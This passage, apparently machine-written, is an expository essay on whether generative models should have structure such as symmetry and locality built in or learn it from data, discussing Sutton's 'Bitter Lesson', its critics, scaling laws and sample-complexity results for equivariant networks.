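# The bitter lesson and generative models: whether structure in data can be learned or has to be built in

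## Generative models and the places where structure can be built in

A generative model is trained to produce new samples that resemble its training data. Language models write text, image generators produce pictures, and other generative models propose molecules, proteins, three-dimensional scenes or rows of a table. All of these data have structure. Words come in an order, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a molecule is still the same molecule after it is rotated. A designer can build such facts into the model before training or let a more general model learn them from the data. The best-known argument for the more general model is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

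A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. Its architecture, which is fixed before training, determines which parts of the network connect and which weights they share. Built-in structure is a fact about the data that the designer encodes in the architecture, the input units or the output rules. A generic model makes few assumptions about any one kind of data. It is usually a standard transformer, the design behind most language models.

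### How generative models learn

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat a dataset as a finite sample from an unknown probability distribution, p_data. The network, with parameters φ, defines another distribution, p_φ, and training brings the two closer. The usual measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the data of log p_data(x) − log p_φ(x). The first term doesn't depend on the network, so reducing the divergence means raising the average log-probability that the model gives to real examples. This is called maximum likelihood, and it penalises omissions heavily because the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data.

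An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on those before it. It relies on the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the training loss is the sum, over all positions, of −log of the probability the network assigned to the actual next element. If the network assigned the correct word a probability of one quarter, the loss at that position is log 4, about 1.39.

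The chain rule holds for every distribution, so using it assumes nothing about language. Language models introduce an assumption by using the same parameters at every position. In principle each position could have its own parameters, but *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) points out that this would take too much data and storage with contexts of ten thousand elements or more. The paper also supports sharing parameters on the grounds that people express similar ideas in sentences of different lengths.

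A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a clean example x₀, draws random noise ε and mixes them:

x_i = a_i x₀ + √(1 − a_i²) ε

Here i is the noise level, and a_i falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the level rises. The network receives the mixture and the level and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error ‖ε_φ(x_i, i) − ε‖², averaged over examples, levels and draws of noise. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, so the network cannot recover ε exactly. The prediction with the lowest error is the average of all the noises that could have produced x_i. At high noise levels that average corresponds to a blurry picture, so generation goes in small steps. The sampler starts from pure noise, and at each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. The original method typically takes a thousand steps.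 The sampler settles the overall layout in the early steps and fills in the detail later.

Flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, mixes data and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and trains the network to predict the velocity ε − x₀. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) writes noise prediction, clean-data prediction and flow matching as one squared-error loss with three targets. *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) derives flow matching as an equivalent reformulation of denoising, and disputes its reputation for being simpler, which comes from its paths looking straight.

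The designer still has to choose the network under either objective. Next-element prediction requires some function from a prefix to a list of probabilities, and denoising requires some function from a noisy example to an estimate of the same shape.

### Which inputs may affect which outputs

Networks consist of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers or vectors into another. In a fully connected layer, every input affects every output through a separate weight for each pair. Convolution, message passing and attention are more selective arrangements.

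A convolution computes each output from a small window of inputs around the same position, and it uses the same weights at every position. For a sequence, the formula is h_t = Σ F_m x_{t+m}, where m runs from −M to M and the matrices F_m make up the filter. Within one layer, an input more than M places from position t does not affect h_t.

Message passing works on a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A small network computes a message along each edge from the features of the two nodes it joins. Each node sums its incoming messages, and a second small network updates the node from the total. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the numbering of the nodes makes no difference. These steps make up one layer, so information travels one edge per layer.

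Attention lets every element affect every other and computes from the content how strongly. The layer multiplies each element's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes a weight for each pair and a weighted average of the values:

α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l/√d),  h_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where d is the length of the key vectors. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, sets these equations beside those of message passing and finds the same computation, carried out on a graph in which every node neighbours every other.

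*Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) describes each type of attention by the graph it assumes. A designer removes an edge by masking it, setting the pair's score to minus infinity before the exponential so that its weight becomes zero. A causal mask removes all edges from later elements to earlier ones, as text generation requires. A window mask keeps only the last few elements, and a mask can also keep only the edges that match the bonds of a particular molecule.

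Full attention lets every element interact with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of elements. Joshi observes that it is still faster than a graph network on current hardware for typical problem sizes. Graphics chips are very fast at the large dense matrix products that attention uses and slow at collecting messages from scattered neighbours, as graph networks do. Graph networks can therefore take orders of magnitude longer to train.

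### Inductive bias, invariance and equivariance

Any finite set of examples fits many different functions. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of these functions to others that fit the training data equally well. Someone who draws a straight line through a scatter of points, for example, has a bias toward linear functions. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) write in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that an inductive bias often trades flexibility for lower sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. A bias that does not match the data makes the result worse.

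Two kinds of assumption, locality and symmetry, recur in the rest of the subject. Locality means that each part of the output depends mainly on nearby parts of the input. A symmetry is a change to the input, such as a rotation, that leaves the right answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. When a molecule rotates, for example, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. The full collection of such changes is called the symmetry group. A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every change g in the group, and equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x). An equivariant network satisfies the second equation whatever its weights. Without this constraint, a network may come close after training but is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

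*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) shows by example that ordinary layers easily break rotational symmetry. The common ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the vector (1, 1) by 180 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (0, 0), whereas applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, −1).

A convolutional layer, which has the guarantee for shifts built in, needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. For a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels and an output of the same size, a fully connected layer has one weight for each pair of input and output pixels, or 784 × 784 = 614,656 in all. A convolution with a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights.

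If the picture is black except for one bright pixel in row 10, column 10, the convolution outputs its nine weights, in reverse order, around that spot. When the pixel moves one column to the right, so do the nine numbers, as f(gx) = g f(x) requires. The fully connected layer responds to the first picture with the 784 weights that lead out of pixel (10, 10), and to the second with the 784 that lead out of pixel (10, 11). No constraint links these two sets of weights, so the layer has to learn how to respond to a bright spot separately for each column.

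The fully connected layer can still reproduce the convolution, but training has to find the right pattern of weights, with 607,932 at zero and the remaining 6,724 sharing nine distinct values. The convolution is less flexible and cannot reproduce most fully connected layers. Its guarantee also has a flaw at the border, where the window hangs over the edge and the designer must decide what to put there, as the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) mentions. Designers usually build invariant networks by adding up all the outputs of an equivariant layer, which gives an invariant number.

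Battaglia and colleagues compare layers by their connections and their reuse of weights. The same comparison, with attention added, looks like this:

| Layer | Inputs that can affect one output | Weights | Change the layer respects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All | One per input–output pair | None |
| Convolution | A fixed window | One filter for all positions | Shifts |
| Message passing | Neighbours in a given graph | One message function for all edges | Renumbering of nodes |
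| Attention, no mask or position codes | All, with strengths computed from content | Three matrices for all elements | Reordering of elements |

### Where structure can enter

Architecture is only part of the story. A designer has seven places in which to put knowledge about the data.

- The input units. Most language models read tokens, which are frequent strings of characters. Byte-pair encoding builds them by merging the commonest neighbouring pair again and again: Baptista and colleagues give the string abcababc, which becomes dcddc once d stands for ab, and then ede once e stands for dc. For images, the model CLIP turns 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 units with 768 numbers each.
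- Connectivity, through windows, graphs and masks.
- Shared weights, as in the convolution above.
- Output constraints. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how rigid objects move and collide. Their networks propose a shift and a rotation for every small face of an object, and a fixed rule averages the proposals and moves the whole object accordingly. No output can bend an object. In preliminary tests this did substantially better than predicting each corner's position or velocity directly.
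- Loss terms, such as a penalty on large weights, which favours some solutions without forbidding the rest.
- Data augmentation, that is, training on transformed copies of the examples, so that the data show a symmetry that the architecture does not contain.
- The choice of training data. Developers of commercial language models filter out duplicates and harmful text, and they often train several times with different shares of prose, code and mathematics to improve particular skills.

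Units, connections, shared weights and output constraints restrict the model on every input, including inputs unlike any in training. Loss terms, augmentation and data selection only change what the model is likely to learn. Position codes are an intermediate case. They are vectors added to each element according to its place in the sequence. Joshi calls them hints about structure, which the network may use or ignore.

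### How generic a generic model is

The transformer has assumptions of its own, and one of them is easy to prove. Write the input as a matrix X with one row per element, and reorder the rows with a permutation matrix P. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives the short calculation that follows from this:

softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ/√d) PV = P softmax(QKᵀ/√d) PᵀPV = P softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

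The output is the old output in the new order, because PᵀP is the identity. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result by induction to a whole transformer with no positional signal. Such a network gives "dog" the same output vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and training cannot change that. The same property is an advantage for an unordered set of atoms. Text models need position codes or a causal mask to break the symmetry, and the mask itself presupposes an order.

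A model can be called generic only with respect to a particular kind of structure. Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, and they note that even the standard one is hardly free of inductive biases. Both networks were equivariant to reordering, had attention heads that only connected faces of the same object, and used the rule that keeps objects rigid. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding one more assumption, equivariance to rotations. Most comparisons between generic and structured models likewise add an assumption to a model that already has several.

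### Scaling laws

If a generic model can learn what a structured one contains from the start, the practical matter is how much the learning costs. Researchers measure this with scaling laws, fitted power laws that give a model's error as a function of its size, data or training compute. Brehmer and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues with first observing such a law for language models, in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues with improving the method in 2022. The general form is

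L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error on new data, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since several words may reasonably follow the same sentence. The other two terms are the error added by the limited size of the model and the limited amount of training. A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many training runs.

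Training compute C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. For a plain transformer, C ≈ 6ND, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes its prediction and about four more when training works out the corrections to the parameters. A model with a billion parameters (N) trained on 20 billion tokens (D) needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Networks that reuse each weight more often do more arithmetic per parameter, so the constant is larger than six. For the rotation-equivariant transformer of Brehmer and colleagues, it was about 61.

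For a given C, one can choose the N and D that make L smallest. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising over N gives

L = E + F/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

The exponent γ sets how fast error falls as compute grows, and the prefactor F sets the level it falls from. If α and β are both 0.5, then γ is 0.25. Sixteen times the compute is then enough to train a model four times as large on four times as many tokens, which halves the avoidable part of the error.

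Built-in structure could improve either the prefactor or the exponent, with very different consequences. Suppose a structured model has half the prefactor of a generic one and both have an exponent of 0.25. The generic model then needs sixteen times the compute to match it at any budget. Now suppose the structured model's exponent is only 0.20. It still starts with half the error, but the generic model catches up when C^0.05 = 2, at about a million times the starting budget. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring both models over a wide range of budgets. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the structured model's lead in the second case shrinks only from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4, which is easy to mistake for a constant advantage when the measurements are noisy.

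## Sutton's argument and the replies to it

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), he draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin, and that researchers keep losing time by building in their own knowledge instead.

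### The argument of the essay

Sutton's explanation is that the price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, a trend he treats as a generalisation of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He argues that most researchers nevertheless plan as if computing power were constant, in which case human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

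Sutton's conclusion does not follow from falling compute prices alone. It also requires that structured models gain less from extra compute than generic ones do. Suppose that a generic model needs sixteen times the compute to match a structured one at any budget. If the price of compute halves every two years, the same money buys sixteen times as much after eight years. But the structured model can use the cheaper compute too, so it stays ahead by the same factor.

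Sutton gives three reasons why building in human knowledge would conflict with relying on computation, though he grants that the two need not conflict in principle. Human knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale, time spent on one approach is lost to the other, and researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in.

Sutton's evidence is historical, and he sums it up in four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back progress. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

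Sutton's first case is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, hidden Markov models, which are statistical models fitted to data, beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early computer vision methods relied on edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed descriptions of image patches. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced them.

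Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests, because Deep Blue combined search with built-in human knowledge. Michael Nielsen points out in rough notes on the essay that it examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture something, and it was critical in the second game against Kasparov. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, had no such features and learned from the rules and self-play alone. Nielsen guesses that its method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997.

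*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish lagged behind Leela, a program built around a large self-taught network, but overtook it after Stockfish's developers trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's and added it to their own fast search. This result is consistent with Sutton's argument, because the new network replaced handwritten rules for evaluating positions, and the program won by search and learning, the two methods he recommends. It does count against the idea that the largest network always wins, but Sutton did not propose that.

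Near the end of the essay, Sutton lists things that designers should not build in because their complexity is endless, including space, objects and symmetries. Yet he says the successful vision networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution itself builds in an assumption about space and a symmetry under shifts.

One way to reconcile the passages is to read the essay as describing a trend toward fewer built-in assumptions. On that reading, convolution was acceptable because it assumed less than edge detectors did, and it should eventually disappear too. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* applies this reading to vision and graphics, and cites Vincent Sitzmann's prediction that camera poses will also disappear. The other way is to limit the warning to theories about the contents of minds, the subject of the sentence containing the list. Convolution would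 then count as part of a general learning method. The wording supports either reading, so both sides of a dispute about symmetry can quote the essay.

### Three claims and their premises

People cite the bitter lesson for at least three claims. One is the historical generalisation that general methods overtook knowledge-based ones. Another is advice to researchers to work on methods that improve with computation. A third is a rule that the designer of a particular model should leave known structure out of it.

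The historical claim depends on Sutton's cases being accurate and representative. Nielsen doubts that they are representative, noting that better algorithms that came from human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large integers than faster computers have. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton himself called the generalisation an empirical observation about the past seventy years that need not hold for the next seventy.

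Sutton's advice on strategy holds only if computation keeps getting cheaper and general methods keep turning it into better results within a period that matters to the researcher. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

The design rule needs much more support. Someone training a model this year has a fixed budget and a fixed dataset. Leaving the structure out helps only if the generic model overtakes the structured one within that budget, and a general trend cannot show at what budget that happens. A designer could accept the history and the advice and still use an equivariant network for the current task.

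All three claims also depend on data, which Sutton mentions only in passing, when he credits "huge training sets" for progress in speech recognition. In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, more computation allows a larger model (N), but if the amount of data (D) is fixed, the error (L) cannot fall below E + B/D^β. If β is 0.5 and built-in structure halves B, a generic model needs four times as many examples to reach the same floor as the structured one, and under this formula more computation cannot make up for a lack of examples.

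This limit does not arise in games, because a program produces its own data by playing. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, thinks readers were wrong to carry the lesson over from chess and Go to text. Self-play gives data of uniform quality in whatever part of the game the program needs to practise, whereas people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it.

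### Scarce data and relocated effort

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made the missing premise the centre of his reply. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, quotes Welling's view that the most fundamental lesson of machine learning is the trade-off between bias and variance. For predictions scored by squared error, the expected error is the sum of three parts:

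expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average over many possible training sets, for example because the model's assumptions rule out the right answer. Variance is how much the fitted model would change if it were trained on a different sample of the same size. Strong assumptions reduce variance and may add bias. More data also reduces variance, so with enough of it a designer can drop the assumptions. Welling argues that when data are scarce, human knowledge has to compensate. For self-driving cars, for example, he recommends stronger assumptions, such as the physics of the world.

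Little in Sutton's essay contradicts Welling's view. The essay's four fields fit Welling's rule as well as Sutton's, because each either had plentiful data by the time general methods won or could produce it by self-play. But Sutton treats the need for human knowledge as temporary, while Welling expects it to last as long as data are scarce, which in some fields may be permanently. An assumption that is exactly true also adds no bias, so bias is no reason to remove it, even when data are abundant.

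The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed more sharply in *A Better Lesson*, published within about a week of the essay. He begins with convolutional networks, which people designed to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture. He expects that making a network learn this from examples would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. This is a strong criticism of Sutton's design rule, because Sutton's own example of success has this assumption built in. However, Brooks gives no measurement to support the predicted increase.

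Brooks also argues that general methods move human work instead of removing it. A vision network once mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says people do not make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. A developer could program this ability, known as colour constancy, or assemble and label a training set large enough to teach it. Brooks thinks the second option builds in knowledge just as much as the first. Someone must also choose the network and the training procedure.

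Rezaee (2026) reviews 186 papers in *The Illusion of Replacement* and finds a related pattern in language models applied to structured data. Researchers in several fields turned their data into text, found that this lost some of the structure, and restored it in another way. Some protein modellers, for instance, added tokens that describe three-dimensional shape, and chemists attached graph-based tools to models that read molecules as strings. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has been "relocated rather than eliminated". However, the review concerns models that receive structure through language, and their failures do not show that a generic network trained directly on atomic coordinates must also fail.

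Rogers reports something similar for text. Developers now choose training data to raise scores on selected benchmarks, which reminds Rogers of the old practice of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand.

The argument that human effort has only moved elsewhere partly answers Sutton. It refutes the idea that AI advances without human ingenuity, but Sutton makes the narrower complaint that building knowledge into a program stops it from improving. A labelled dataset does not obviously have that fault, since developers can extend it without redesigning the network. Brooks answers that a fair comparison has to count everything a solution requires, including people, energy and money, which Sutton's essay does not do.

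Brooks's last objections are to Sutton's economic premise, which concerns the cost of a unit of computation. He cites computer architects who report that the doubling time for computation on a single chip is stretching from one year towards twenty. He adds that a self-driving car uses about 2,500 watts for computing and a human brain about 20. But the cost of a unit of computation can fall even if single chips improve slowly. Nielsen lists specialised chips and three-dimensional manufacturing among the remaining sources of improvement, and guesses that computation may still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. The power limit does matter for small robots, which must carry their energy with them.

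### Exact symmetries in physics

Physicists object with examples from lattice field theory, where the structure is known exactly. The theory replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points, so that a computer can calculate the behaviour of fields such as the one that binds quarks together. Generative models can help by proposing configurations of the field. In a tweet that Nielsen quotes, the physicist Kyle Cranmer says some of these problems are nearly hopeless for traditional deep learning but workable when the network enforces the symmetries. He says learning without built-in symmetries seems to take much more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more.

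The exponential is plausible because, in theories of the forces between particles, a symmetry transformation can be chosen separately at each point of the grid, whereas a rotation of a molecule applies to the whole molecule. With only two choices per point, a grid of 16 points allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and each further point doubles the number. Data augmentation can cover only a tiny share of them. A generic network may still learn the rule without training on every combination. Cranmer was reporting experience in a tweet and gave no controlled comparison.

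Danilo Rezende of DeepMind made the point more generally in a reply to him, which Nielsen also quotes. Rezende suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. His examples of fields that progressed by combining domain knowledge with machine learning are lattice calculations, molecular dynamics, protein folding and computer graphics.

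Rezende's distinction fits Sutton's own cases rather well. AlphaZero used the rules of chess but no human advice about good positions. Vision researchers gave up edge detectors but kept the symmetry under shifts. Both discarded approximate human judgements while keeping exact facts. Sutton's reason for leaving out space and symmetries, that their complexity is endless, also hardly applies to a symmetry that can be written in one line of mathematics. It applies more to objects or the behaviour of other agents, for which nobody has an exact formula.

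A newer comparison from particle physics weakens the case for always building symmetry into the network. *Explicit or Implicit?*, by Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues, compares L-GATr, a network with physical symmetries in its architecture, with OmniLearn, which learns the structure of the data through large-scale pre-training. It tests them on three difficult tasks: correcting measurements for detector distortions, estimating how much likelier the data are under one hypothesis than another, and finding unusual events with only weak labels. The two performed comparably on all three, within the statistical precision of the tests. Pre-training can evidently replace built-in symmetry on some problems where physicists know the symmetry. The tasks did not include lattice field theory, so the results do not contradict Cranmer's example.

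When a network with a built-in symmetry performs worse than a less constrained one, the constraint may exclude the best solution, in which case the designer should relax it. Alternatively, the best solution may satisfy the constraint but be hard to reach in training. A better training method could then close the gap and keep the symmetry guarantee. A scaling curve alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so experiments on how equivariant networks train bear on Sutton's third observation.

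### Generalisation outside the training distribution

The replies so far concern how much data or computation a model needs to do well on data like its training data. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) consider data that differ from the training data. They argue that more data and computing power are important but not enough unless researchers also add inductive biases.

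Their argument starts from the standard assumption in learning theory that test and training examples come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, good training results imply nothing about test results. Any prediction about a new distribution therefore needs some other assumption about how it relates to the old one. They contrast E = mc², which holds whatever else changes, with a rule that a country's output grows by 5 per cent a year, which may fit the past perfectly but fail when circumstances change. A learning method that only matches past data does not favour rules of the first kind.

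They propose assumptions about causes. One is that a change in the world usually alters only a few causal variables and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Another is that each piece of knowledge involves only a few variables. A model that used both assumptions could adapt to a new situation by revising one small part of itself. They admit that how to combine such assumptions in a single system is largely an open question.

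They also concede part of Sutton's argument. Following Welling, they describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise", which more real data can replace. They expect even a good assumption to help less on very large datasets, where the flaws of an imperfect one are most apparent. They recommend testing assumptions by how well a model transfers to new tasks with few examples.

Their logical point holds, but it does not show that the extra assumptions belong in the architecture. Goyal and Bengio count pre-training as an inductive bias, and a wider range of training data can make an unfamiliar situation familiar. In 2025 Patel made a practical version of this argument to Sutton, saying that language models had gone from failing at basic mathematics to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody knows what was in the models' training data, and that finding the only possible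 solution to a problem is not generalisation. His first answer cannot apply to a problem that a model was the first to solve.

Sutton's diagnosis is close to Goyal and Bengio's. He told Patel that gradient descent, the standard training method, does nothing to make a network generalise well, and that networks generalise well only when researchers have tried different arrangements until one worked. He wants an algorithm that finds good ways to generalise by itself, whereas Goyal and Bengio want to identify the right assumptions and supply them.

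### Sutton on large language models

Many people take large language models as the clearest confirmation of the bitter lesson. Rogers distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The soft reading is that methods based on computation have outperformed methods based on human knowledge, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that language models support even the soft reading.

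Sutton has his own doubts about language models. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. When Patel asked why such a system could not start from a language model, Sutton replied that it could in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly because researchers become locked into that approach.

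He took the same position at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he treated language models as both an example of his lesson and a counterexample, and said it remained to be seen whether something else would supersede them. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he again called them both a positive and a negative example, because they allowed enormous scaling at first but the supply of human text is finite. He rejected synthetic data as a solution, calling it "a big mistake" and arguing that any program that generates data describes a far smaller world than the real one. Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good.

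These remarks broaden what Sutton means by human knowledge. In 2019 he meant knowledge that researchers put into their programs, and a transformer trained on web text contains little of that. In 2025 and 2026 he also counted the text. By this standard, a model trained to imitate human writing depends on human knowledge whatever its architecture. Rogers thinks this is unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to represent.

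The wider standard leaves the choice of architecture open, because an agent that learns from experience needs a network too. Sutton wants his agent's design to contain nothing specific to the world, and imagines that its core might fit in five pages of code. He is less strict about prior knowledge in general. In the Sequoia Capital interview he said there is nothing wrong with it and that it should work together with learning. At MIT he predicted that future textbooks will allow for building in "some good domain knowledge" alongside the knowledge an agent develops for itself.

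## What a correct assumption saves in theory, and what depth can learn unaided

Whether a known fact is worth building into a network depends on how many examples a generic network needs to learn it. Learning theory gives definite answers in some simple cases, and researchers have tested several of these answers on artificial data whose structure they know exactly.

### The cost of a larger class of functions

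Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate functions, one of which is correct, and picks any candidate that fits all the training examples. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. A bad candidate gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are fewer than |H| bad candidates, so the chance that at least one of them fits the data is below |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the designer will accept, gives a sufficient number of examples:

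n ≈ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert's class and a generic class that contains it and is a million times larger. Picking one function from the larger class takes log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 20 more bits. The formula uses the natural logarithm, and ln 10⁶ ≈ 13.8, so at 1 per cent error the generic class needs roughly 1,400 more examples. That is a modest increase, and it protects against a mistake by the expert, since no amount of data will help if the smaller class does not contain the right function.

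For neural networks, though, a factor of a million is tiny. If each weight takes 16 bits and each output is scored only as right or wrong, the formula gives about 10,000 examples for the 3 × 3 convolution, which has nine weights, and about 680 million for the fully connected layer on 28 × 28 pixels, which has 614,656 weights.

A finer version of the bound avoids this penalty. It gives every function a description length in bits, and the learner picks the shortest description that fits the data. The length of the correct function's description then replaces log₂|H| in the bound. Even among fully connected layers, a convolution has a short description: nine numbers and an instruction to repeat them. Yang and colleagues prove that the bound grows by at most a constant factor if a generic description language needs at most C times as many bits as the expert's for every function the expert can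 describe.

The theorem assumes a learner that always finds the shortest description, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. Brooks's prediction that learning the symmetry under shifts would take many orders of magnitude more resources resembles the calculation with 680 million examples, and the case for generic models resembles the calculation with short descriptions. Which is closer to the truth depends on what training finds.

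Both versions also assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, an assumption Goyal and Bengio drop. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares an equivariant network with an unconstrained one, both trained on a limited range of rotations. Within that range, the equivariant network had no advantage. Over all rotations, the equivariant network's error fell from 0.939 to 0.433 as the training set grew, while the unconstrained network's error never fell below 1.6.

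### The factor of |G|

If a function gives the same answer for every version of an input transformed by a symmetry group G, one labelled example gives the answer for all |G| versions. This suggests that building the symmetry into a model should cut the number of labelled examples it needs by a factor of |G|.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved this for a method that predicts a value from the similarity of an input to the training examples. The error is proportional to

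(σ² · vol / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, n the number of examples and s the smoothness of the target function. The volume vol and the dimension d belong to the space that remains after merging all inputs that the symmetry relates to one another. A finite group divides the volume by |G| and leaves the dimension alone, so n examples do the work of n·|G|. In scaling-law terms this improves the prefactor.

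A continuous group can also lower the dimension, which improves the exponent. For example, if temperature on the globe depends only on latitude, rotation about the polar axis leaves it unchanged, so d falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and cutting the error tenfold takes 18 times as many examples instead of 32. Symmetries such as the rotation of a molecule are continuous, so on this theory the advantage of building them in should grow with the amount of data.

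The theorem does not cover neural networks that learn their own features. Even for kernel methods, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain approaches |G| only as the number of examples increases. The gain can be smaller when data is scarce, which is when a designer most needs it.

### Measuring the saving

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested the prediction with small neural networks. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and the label alternates between 1 and 0 around the ring, like the petals of a flower and the gaps between them. With n petals, rotating a point by 1/n of a full circle leaves its label unchanged, so |G| = n. The model with this symmetry built in runs its network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs. Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at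 least three of five runs reached 80 per cent accuracy.

With 12 petals, the symmetric model needed 400 examples and a plain network needed 6,400. That ratio of 16 is close to the predicted 12. Adly's training sets doubled in size at each step, so the nearest ratios the experiment could produce were 8 and 16. Over seven group sizes n, the saving grew as n^1.28, where the theory predicts n¹. The exponent is very uncertain, because an interval that allows for differences between runs spans −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with finer steps was inconclusive.

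The symmetric model saves only data. It runs its network n times on each example, so if it needs n times fewer examples, it uses about as much training compute as the plain model. Cheaper compute does not remove this advantage in data.

Adly also built in a wrong symmetry, with rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle, and describes the result as worse than no constraint. The point estimate is consistent with this, since the saving relative to the plain network shrank as n^−0.77. But the interval for the exponent runs from −1.93 to 1.48, so it is unclear whether the wrong symmetry did worse than the plain network. It clearly did worse than the right symmetry, though both models had the same weights, the same compute and the same number of rotated copies. The benefit therefore comes from the assumption being correct, not from averaging as such.

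Another model had no built-in symmetry but was trained on rotated copies of the data. It mostly failed to reach 80 per cent accuracy with three or more petals when Adly tested it on single points. Adly then also averaged its outputs over rotated copies at test time, and its accuracy exactly matched the symmetric model's after every pass through the data, because the two models were now performing the same computation.

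The failure on single points is weak evidence about ordinary data augmentation, which scores each copy separately. Adly's training loss scored only the average over the copies, so nothing in training required the network to classify any single copy correctly. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) analyses augmentation as averaging over the group and proves that it too reduces the amount of data needed.

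### A symmetry that nearly holds

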